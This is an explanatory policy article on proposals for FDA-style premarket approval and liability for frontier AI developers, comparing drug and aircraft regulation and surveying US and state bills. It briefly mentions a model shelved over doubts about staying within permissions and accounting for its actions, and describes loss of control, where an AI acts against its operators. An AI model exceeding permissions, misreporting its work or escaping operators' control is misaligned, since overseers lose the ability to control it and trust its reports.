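# Regulating frontier AI developers like drug makers: safety trials before release and no liability shields

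## The proposal and who supports it

Several prominent AI researchers want governments to treat the companies that build the most powerful AI models much as they treat drug makers. The full proposal has two parts, approval and liability. Before releasing a new model, a company would have to put it through safety trials and convince outside experts that it is safe enough. If the model still hurt somebody, the company could face ordinary lawsuits, with no special immunity and no cap on what a court could award. A person can support either part without the other. Most of the law at issue is American. Bills in Congress would set up some form of approval, but none had passed by early December 2026.

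### Models, tests and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and chat with teenagers, whereas a specialised system such as AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. Legislators need a threshold that companies can check for themselves, so they often define a frontier model by the computing power or money used to train it. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A deployer builds a model, often somebody else's, into a product such as a tutoring app.

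A developer first trains a model to predict vast quantities of human writing, which sets billions of internal numbers called weights. Further training then rewards the answers and actions the developer prefers. No engineer writes the model's behaviour as rules, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave.

People in the field call such a test an evaluation. Some evaluations measure capability. Testers might ask the model for help growing a dangerous virus, or give it a simulated company network and see how far it breaks in. Others measure conduct, such as whether the model stays within the permissions a user gave it and reports honestly on what it did. Testers also do red teaming, in which they try to bypass a model's safeguards through conversation.

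At present the developer usually decides what to do about the results. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and kept within its permissions, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, had said that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at sustained, difficult work but still weak on permissions and on accounting for its own actions. Under an approval regime, someone with no stake in the launch would have decided whether to release the model.

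Release means making a model available outside the company that trained it. Usually people use the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can still change or withdraw it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall an open-weights model after that. Developers also use models internally, often well before release, to write code or help with AI research.

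### How a lawsuit for harm works

A person who has suffered harm (the plaintiff) files a claim in court against the person or company they hold responsible (the defendant). The plaintiff has to show that the harm happened, that the defendant's conduct or product caused it, and that the defendant is legally liable for it. In most such cases the standard of proof is "more likely than not".

Courts can hold a defendant liable on several grounds. Negligence covers harm from a failure to take reasonable care. Product liability covers harm from a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if nobody was careless. A plaintiff who wins receives money, called damages, though many cases settle before a verdict. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and testimony from the other, which can reveal safety records that a company never meant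 to publish. In the United States, most of this is state law. A liability shield is any rule that blocks or limits lawsuits that ordinary law would allow.

Vasiliki Bednar, who runs the Canadian SHIELD Institute for Public Policy, compared chatbots to toasters when she testified to Canadian parliamentarians about AI liability. In her testimony on openparliament.ca, she pointed out that someone whose toaster burns them has a warranty, a set of standards and the right to sue, and she asked what a person can do when a chatbot encourages them to hurt themselves. Causation complicates the comparison, because a toaster burns the skin directly, whereas a chatbot's words cause harm through a decision the user makes. A defendant will make this argument in court.

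### Tegmark's version

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has given the most developed statement of the approval idea. The institute, a nonprofit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training larger AI systems, and its own model bills cover liability. In early 2026 Tegmark testified by video to a Canadian House of Commons committee that was studying AI regulation. The official House record lists him alongside Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, and David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

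Tegmark told the committee that a company should have to "demonstrate to independent, government-appointed experts that the harms are outweighed by benefits", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The company would carry the burden of proof, but a model with a known danger could still pass if its benefits outweighed its harms.

Tegmark would begin with child safety, and he openly gave a political reason. He thinks such a rule can pass now, with support running from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The first standard might be that a chatbot must not greatly raise the risk of suicide among children. Once that precedent exists, he would add national security standards, so that no company could sell a model that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons or release one that could overthrow the government. The standards would extend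 in the same way to loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it in time.

The weak point in this sequence is that the precedent may extend a regulator's legal power further than its testing methods. At a World Economic Forum session in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), Tegmark noted that a company with a new pill that might increase suicidal thoughts in teenagers must test for that effect in a clinical trial before selling it. A trial of a companion chatbot could copy that design fairly closely. Medicine has nothing like a trial of whether a model could overthrow a government, so a regulator whose experience was with chatbots would have to invent one.

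Tegmark denies that this would stop AI. He told the Canadian committee in another exchange (also on openparliament.ca) that he wanted to pause only products that do more harm than good, such as "AI girlfriends for 12-year-olds", and that nobody accuses Health Canada of pausing medicine when it rejects a drug that hasn't been through trials. His institute went further in October 2025, when it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

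He defended that statement in a debate, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball objected that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any workable definition would cover systems that people want. Tegmark replied that the law need not define it. Congress would name the harms that society will not accept, and each company would have to show that its model would not cause them. He compared this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not have stopped the next drug, which might damage kidneys. Requiring companies to run trials, count every side effect and weigh them against the benefits covers both kinds of harm.

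Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide harmed over 100,000 American babies. Emilia Javorsky writes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that estimates start at about 10,000 children and that the reports of birth defects came from Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had turned down the American application because she found the company's evidence of safety inadequate. Her decision supports Tegmark's argument for safety trials before release better than his own version of the story does.

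### From Marcus to Hinton

The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, is older than Tegmark's testimony. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes growing calls in early 2023 for scrutiny of AI before release. In May of that year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, along with an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them. He reasoned that if a company plans to release a product to 100 million people, someone should review it first.

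Javorsky, a physician-scientist at Tegmark's institute, proposed institutional details in 2024. She wanted developers to bear the burden of proof and be required to report problems found after release, and she wanted a regulator with full access to the model and the authority to audit. She also acknowledged a drawback of drug regulation. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she put part of the blame on regulators who have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one.

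Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, has warned about the technology's dangers since he left Google in 2023. In June 2024, he wanted governments to make companies run safety experiments, according to Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’*. By October 2026, he wanted a much stronger requirement, that companies also pass the tests, and *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported this as a call for an FDA-style approval system.

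Hinton made that call on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. According to 凤凰网, he said that nobody can invent a drug and just start selling it, that convincing the FDA costs around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer account from a Chinese business site, adds that he had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators. This was probably the 16 September briefing that Stan (2026) announced in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, with both Hinton and Tegmark taking part. That may explain why the two men now sound so alike.

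Hinton's version is looser than Tegmark's, and in both Chinese accounts it concerns approval and does not address lawsuits. He does not expect AI to stop, because it is too useful and too profitable, and he prefers to think of regulation as a steering wheel rather than a brake. He guessed that perhaps one or two years remain before things get far worse, because developers increasingly use AI to improve AI. A week after the podcast came out, Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported an open letter that also called for AI security breaches to be made public. Signing that letter does not imply support for approval, because an international regulator could exist without any power over releases.

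### Supporters of part of the proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the approval half of the proposal. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why Anthropic had until then concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data about AI's effects on jobs. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and that rules written too early might have added paperwork while missing the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models pose serious risks to computer security.

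Amodei's plan would require a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the results pointed to unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Amodei also wants strong security for model weights, prompt reporting of incidents, and safeguards against officials using the blocking power to reward friends.

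Amodei's proposal differs from Tegmark's in practice. A companion chatbot that deepened depression in teenagers would fail Tegmark's opening test but fall outside Amodei's four areas. Tegmark would require companies to get approval, whereas Amodei describes something closer to a veto, which the government would use when it found the risk too high. The list of measures in Amodei's section on regulation does not mention liability.

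Amodei mentions drugs as a fair comparison but takes the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his model. Elsewhere in the essay he complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Given Hinton's one or two years, the drug analogy has a problem on its supporters' own numbers, because an AI regulator that moved at the FDA's pace would reach its first decision long after the moment Hinton is worried about.

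Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time. It also predicted that critics would say Anthropic was seeking strict rules to lock in its own lead. Hinton responded more favourably to a later Amodei proposal, "Pace the Frontier". 虎嗅网 reports that he gave the plan an A and the courage to publish it an A+, but remarked that AI companies tend to favour reasonable regulation until someone writes an actual rule.

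Bednar addressed the liability half of the proposal, calling greater liability for AI systems very important. Someone could agree with her without taking a view on approval before release. Even a person who distrusts regulators could hold this position, because courts would judge each harm after it happened and no official would have to predict it.

### Opponents

Ball argues that a new licensing regime would have many side effects and hold back a great deal of good, and that the FDA is a poor model for regulating AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Out of Control, argues that requiring approval rewards the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups and university labs cannot. The essay also objects on constitutional grounds, arguing that AI models produce speech and that American courts rarely let the government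 require permission before someone speaks. Its alternative includes government support for voluntary testing.

Some of the doubters share Tegmark's fears. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast signed the superintelligence statement but dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, because he believes patients should have the right to try unapproved medicines. He might reluctantly accept one if there were no better option. Carpenter (2024), a paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, argues that approval fits frontier models badly in several ways if legislators apply it simplistically. The regulated product is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. Without those estimates, experts cannot easily weigh benefits against harms, as Tegmark's test requires.

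### Public opinion

Tegmark says the public is on his side. In the debate with Ball, he said that 95% of Americans in a new poll did not want a race to superintelligence. He told the Canadian committee that about 95% of Republicans and Democrats agreed on the need to act on child safety. He did not give the question wording for either figure, and neither measures support for requiring approval before release. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children might be satisfied with an age limit, and a voter who dislikes the race might want a treaty or a ban. To measure support for the proposal, pollsters would have to ask whether a company should need the government's permission to release a model, and mention that this requirement might delay useful models.

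## How drugs and aircraft are approved

Tegmark and Hinton take the FDA as their model for AI, while Amodei prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both agencies can keep a dangerous product off the market, but they require different kinds of evidence. A drug company gives its product to some patients and not to others, and compares the outcomes. An aircraft maker has to explain why each system will work and what will happen when it fails.

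### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a promising molecule first tests it in the laboratory and on animals to look for toxic effects and find a dose low enough to try on a person. The FDA has started to phase out some of the animal tests, beginning with those for monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target. The replacements include computer models of toxicity and tests on cultured cells, according to Xtalks, a life-sciences news site.

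The company then needs the FDA's permission to test the drug on people, years before the agency decides whether to approve it for sale. The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details, trial plans and any data from earlier use in humans. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, a team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review it. The team can impose a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the material for volunteers is misleading. Holds are rare. More often the reviewers send comments, and the company may ignore their suggestions as long as the trial meets federal standards. To shorten this stage, the FDA (2026) has proposed a pilot programme in which companies would prepare their applications with academic medical centres or other research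 institutions.

Human testing runs in three phases. The figures below come from the same FDA guide.

| Phase | What it measures | Participants | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The dose a body can tolerate, and immediate side effects | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Early signs of benefit, and more side effects | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
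| III | Whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients, and less common side effects | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares together shows that about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. This figure is rough because the FDA doesn't say which years its percentages cover.

A typical Phase III trial randomly assigns patients to the new drug or to a control, which may be a placebo or the standard treatment. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. Before the trial starts, the company specifies its primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeds. This might be survival after two years, or it might be a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size or blood sugar that stands in for what patients care about. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An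 FDA for AI?* that in some areas of medicine the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogates, because they show up sooner. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and national cancer statistics later showed a dramatic fall in deaths as doctors took it up. But a surrogate can mislead if a drug improves the measurement without helping the patient.

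If the trials succeed, the company submits a new drug application. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. Its reviewers then assess whether the drug is safe and effective for the proposed use, whether the labelling is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the drug consistently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The agency aims to finish a standard review within about ten months. Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that decisions took 21 to 29 months on average before 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. Preliminary figures for applications filed in fiscal 2024 show that the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review. A company that fails in the first round can fix the problem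 and try again.

### What it costs, and how much proof is enough

The whole process easily takes more than seven years, and a single pivotal trial (one on which approval rests) costs between $30 million and $150 million. These estimates come from *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), which Prasad and Makary wrote while they held senior posts at the FDA. Hinton's figure of a billion dollars to convince the agency is closer to economists' estimates for a whole drug programme, which include the cost of failed candidates and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

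Most of the time and money goes into the experiments, and the FDA's own review takes about a year. So the seven or eight years that Amodei complains of are mostly spent making the drug, enrolling patients and waiting to see what happens to them. A product that could be tested in weeks would not have to take that long.

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. For decades the FDA usually took this to mean two successful trials, and it still tells developers in its public guide to submit two. Since 1997, Congress has allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results from a related disease or a well-understood biological mechanism. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that one trial would be the new default.

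The old rule has a simple statistical basis. By convention, a trial of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of making it look beneficial, or 250 in 10,000. If the drug must look beneficial in two trials, the chance falls to about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that it applies to companies that test inert substances at random, whereas modern companies know a good deal about how their drugs work before a large trial begins.

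How much that helps depends on how many of the drugs entering the trial work. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 do, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If each drug had one trial, 270 working drugs and 17 or 18 useless ones would pass, so about one success in 16 would be false. Requiring two trials would cut the false successes to fewer than one, but also reject 27 more working drugs. If only 100 of the 1,000 worked, one success in five would be false after a single trial. The FDA's estimate that only 25–30% of drugs get through Phase III suggests that companies' confidence in the biology is often misplaced, although some of those drugs fail because they are unsafe or because the company runs out of money.

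The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 takes some account of this. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work, and a looser one may be enough where other evidence is strong. The single trial has to be especially persuasive, with a representative group of patients, little missing data and an analysis fixed in advance. Under the draft, trials should also use clinical endpoints rather than surrogates where feasible.

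The guidance is still a draft. Makary has left the agency, and his acting successor has backed away from some policies Makary announced in journals, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The one-trial default has firmer support than a journal article because the FDA issued the draft guidance after Makary left. It also matches what the agency was already doing. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

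### After approval

A trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a rare side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in the trial will have it. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure. FDA's *Step 5* says that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when the agency approves it, and that a true understanding of its safety develops over months and years of use.

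The FDA therefore continues to monitor drugs after approval. Companies must pass on reports of adverse events, meaning any harm a patient suffers while taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* describes how inspectors check that they do. A cluster of reports may lead the agency to change the label or demand a new study, and in serious cases the drug comes off the market. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had been running the trial to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon.

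Post-market studies matter most where approval rested on limited evidence, and companies have often been slow to finish them. Carpenter and Ezell cite *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014), which tracked the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 post-market study commitments (31%) and submitted another eight for FDA review.

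Companies had agreed to do about 90% of post-market studies between 1990 and 2004 without being required to, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. A law that took effect in March 2008 let the FDA require a study whenever it saw signs of a serious risk, and fine a company that failed to comply. Researchers later found that companies had completed 54% of the studies required in 2009 and 2010 after five or six years, and had not started 20%. RAPS reported that FDA officials disputed the researchers' reading of these numbers.

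More recent figures are mixed. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* shows that 489 of 1,636 open requirements (30%) were behind their original schedule in September 2024. About half of the late ones were studies in children, which companies are allowed to delay until a drug is ready for adults. Of the 316 requirements that the FDA set in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35%, another 24% were late, and the agency had released companies from 20%, for instance because a study was no longer feasible. Companies did better on the studies they had volunteered for, fulfilling 69 of 100 from the same year. The combined rate for the two groups is 44%, which is only slightly better than Moore and Furberg's 31% given that companies had an extra year or so.

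A study from July 2026 looks far more encouraging, but it covers a small part of what the FDA requires. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reported that companies had completed 76 of 88 post-market trials (86%) for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. The FDA set an average of 299 requirements a year from fiscal 2018 to 2024, so that completion rate shouldn't be taken as representative of all of them. The study also found that companies were less likely to publish the results of safety trials than of effectiveness trials, by 75% to 94%.

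An agency that approves a product early and relies on later studies to catch mistakes needs a way to make companies do those studies. A company can't sell a drug until it produces the data needed for approval, but after approval it is already earning money from the drug, and bad results could only reduce its sales.

### How the FDA got its veto

The first federal drug law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, gave the government no power to block a new medicine before it went on sale. It let officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove those that were adulterated or falsely labelled. Vaccines were an exception, because a 1902 law had already set up something like premarket approval for them.

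In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, which the law didn't require it to test. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining stock, but they could legally seize it only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't.

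Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But a company could normally go ahead if the agency did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey of the FDA therefore had to keep telling the company behind the thalidomide application that it was incomplete in order to hold the drug back in 1960 and 1961.

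The thalidomide disaster in Europe pushed Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The amendments also gave the agency much more control over drug testing on people. Amodei's veto is closer to the 1938 law than to the 1962 amendments.

Effectiveness became a requirement even though thalidomide's main failing was that it was unsafe. Safety is hard to judge separately from effectiveness. Chemotherapy drugs are poisons, and a regulator can accept their side effects only because it knows how the drugs help patients.

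### Certifying an aircraft

An aircraft maker applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers a design and not an individual aircraft. The company and the agency first settle which rules the design has to meet, usually the ones in force on the day of the application. They then agree how the company will show that it meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory test, inspection or flight. Engineers load the wing to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service. They break a fan blade off inside a running engine to see whether the casing contains it. Volunteers have to get out of a full cabin within 90 seconds using half of the exits. Test pilots fly the aircraft, and the FAA issues the certificate once it is satisfied that the design meets every rule.

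The FAA says certifying an entirely new type of aircraft takes between five and nine years. Aircraft certification, the model Amodei prefers, is therefore no faster than approval by the drug regulator he criticizes.

The company also needs a production certificate, which requires showing that its factory can build every aircraft to the approved design. Each finished aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate. An accident in January 2024 showed why the factory needs separate approval. A panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The design called for four bolts to hold the panel in place, but investigators found that they were missing when the aircraft left the factory because nobody had put them back after a repair.

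Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA oversees its continued airworthiness. Airlines and manufacturers report defects, and the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change something. In the worst cases it grounds the whole fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA and often criticises it, investigates accidents and can recommend rules but not write them. Drug regulation has no real equivalent of the board, so the FDA itself judges whether its approval of a drug was a mistake.

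### Why aviation relies on engineering

Under FAA guidance, a system failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate through test flights, because a hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate a billion hours.

Engineers reach the number by analysis instead. They list the ways each part can fail, using decades of experience with metal fatigue, leaking pipes and broken sensors, and work out how the failures combine. Suppose a plane can be steered with either of two hydraulic systems, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, be enough to cause a catastrophe.

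Multiplying the failure probabilities of backup systems is valid only if the failures are independent. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems at once. Multiplying the three systems' small failure probabilities would have made this seem practically impossible.

Software fits the method badly because it doesn't wear out like a pump. It does what its programmers wrote, including their mistakes. Regulators therefore accept evidence that the company developed the code carefully, instead of a failure rate. The company traces every line to a stated requirement and tests most thoroughly where a fault would do the most harm, which works as long as the requirements are right.

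### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967. For the MAX version, it fitted larger engines further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS took its reading from a single external sensor, although the plane carried two.

During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if the software switched on by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of their manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know how powerful it had become. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the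 agency about this.

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Under an FAA programme called Organization Designation Authorization, they could check parts of the design against the rules and sign off on the agency's behalf, while Boeing continued to pay their salaries. The FAA kept some decisions for itself at first, but it had delegated most of them by the end of the project. In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee found that some of these employees knew of safety concerns and did not pass them to the FAA, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers at Boeing's urging.

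A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway tail stabilizer. In an internal analysis, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe the day after that, and the United States a day later. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

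Delegation only partly explains the disaster. An independent reviewer might also have believed Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots react. But because of delegation, the people who best understood the change to MCAS worked for Boeing, which wanted the certificate, and key FAA officials were judging a weaker version of the software than the one that flew. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation because the FAA has far too few engineers to do without it. The new law requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more say over which of their employees may act on its behalf.

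### Six conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell use the history of drug regulation to identify six conditions an industry must meet before approval can work. The comparison with aviation in the last column is not theirs.

| Condition | How drugs meet it | How far aviation meets it |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines a new drug, usually by its molecule | Well, although one certificate can cover decades of redesigns |
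| Identifiable firms | Costs and patents make developers easy to find | Almost completely, for airliners |
| Tests that measure risk | Doctors know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate their frequency | Well for mechanical parts, less well for software and pilots' reactions |
| Visible testing | Companies need permission for trials, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part | Only partly, where the manufacturer's own staff do the checking |
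| Visible development | Insurers and pharmacies make it hard to sell a secret drug | Almost completely, since nobody can hide an airliner |
| A manageable industry | Few firms work on any one disease, and doctors help to enforce standards | Yes, but with so few firms the regulator depends on their expertise |

Even drugs don't meet all six perfectly. For example, their testing isn't always visible. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* describes an internal FDA analysis that found no results on file for nearly 30% of the trials that probably fall under a legal duty to publish them.

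Carpenter and Ezell attribute these conditions partly to regulation itself. Trials are visible partly because the law makes companies register them, and drug firms are easy to supervise partly because regulation led them to set up departments to deal with the regulator. Drug companies also have an incentive to keep a good reputation with the FDA, because they make much of their money from their newest products and will soon need its approval again. Boeing repeatedly needed the FAA too, but its pilots still deceived the agency.

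The two researchers doubt that frontier AI meets the conditions today, but they say it might later. The FDA's history gives some support to that view. Congress gave the agency its veto in 1938, before the best method of testing drugs was available. Ten years later, British researchers published their study of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which historians usually count as the first modern randomised trial. But preventing the disaster that led to the 1938 law required no new science. Massengill could have discovered that its elixir was poisonous by giving it to a few laboratory animals.

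## What counts as approval, and which laws would require it

The 1938 drug law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object, but the 1962 law made it wait for the agency's decision. Only the 1962 law is approval regulation in the strict sense, in which a company must test its product and may not sell it until a regulator has reviewed the results and given permission.

People use the phrase "FDA for AI" for many looser arrangements. A simple way to sort them is by whether a developer may release its model if the regulator does nothing. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and wants to release it in April, but the agency is so short of staff that nobody opens the file.

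A disclosure law requires the developer to publish its safety plan and test results, after which it can release the model. A mandatory audit adds a check by an outside firm, but even if the auditor's report is damning, the launch goes ahead unless someone else has the power to stop it. Some laws license the firm, much as a city licenses a restaurant without approving every dish, so a developer with a valid licence need not ask again for each model. A government may also have the power to block a release or recall a model, but an official has to decide to use it, and in this example no official has read the file. The model comes out in April under all four arrangements, but not under a law that requires approval.

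Agencies sometimes fail to act for reasons unrelated to a product's safety. During the 43-day US government shutdown in autumn 2025, for example, the FDA could not accept new drug applications that required a fee. When a regulator doesn't act, a law that requires approval delays the product, while a law that only gives the regulator the power to block lets the release go ahead. Legislators choosing between the two are partly deciding whether an overworked regulator will hold up safe products or let unsafe ones through.

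### Tests without a veto, and vetoes without a test

Approval requires both a mandatory test and the power to block a release, and several American proposals include only one of the two. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them for government testing before putting them on the market.

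OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal framework also includes a compulsory test before release, but it gives the government no veto, and the developer may go ahead once the testing deadline has passed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that do not exist yet. If testers cannot finish because nobody knows how to run the test, the developer may still release the model after OpenAI's deadline, whereas strict approval could keep it off the market indefinitely.

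Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill would not require companies to get the department's permission before releasing a model.

California's SB 1047 is harder to classify, because it would have banned dangerous releases without requiring state approval. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explains that the bill would have required risk assessments, safeguards and third-party audits before release, and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. But each developer would have decided for itself whether its model's risk was unreasonable,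 and the state could have sued if it disagreed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, although he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### State and European law

California then passed a disclosure law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's own written plan for finding and reducing the worst risks of its models.

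A federal draft from June 2026 copied much of this approach, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The draft would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions, the risk assessments, what outside parties did and what the developer did to reduce the risks. The report would be due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a developer could publish both at the same time, leaving outsiders no chance to read the report or object before the model is released.

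Disclosure still puts some pressure on developers. A developer that doesn't follow the framework it published under SB 53 risks a civil penalty, though the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue. Journalists, investors and plaintiffs can also use published test results to hold a company to account.

SB 53 also leaves out harm spread across many separate incidents, which matters a great deal to supporters of approval. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. A federal bill published in July by the Office of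 Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) uses the same numbers. If a companion chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, that would probably not count, because no single incident would be large enough. California regulates companion chatbots under a different law, which doesn't require approval either. The child-safety trial that Tegmark wants to start with would therefore need a new definition of harm as well as a new procedure.

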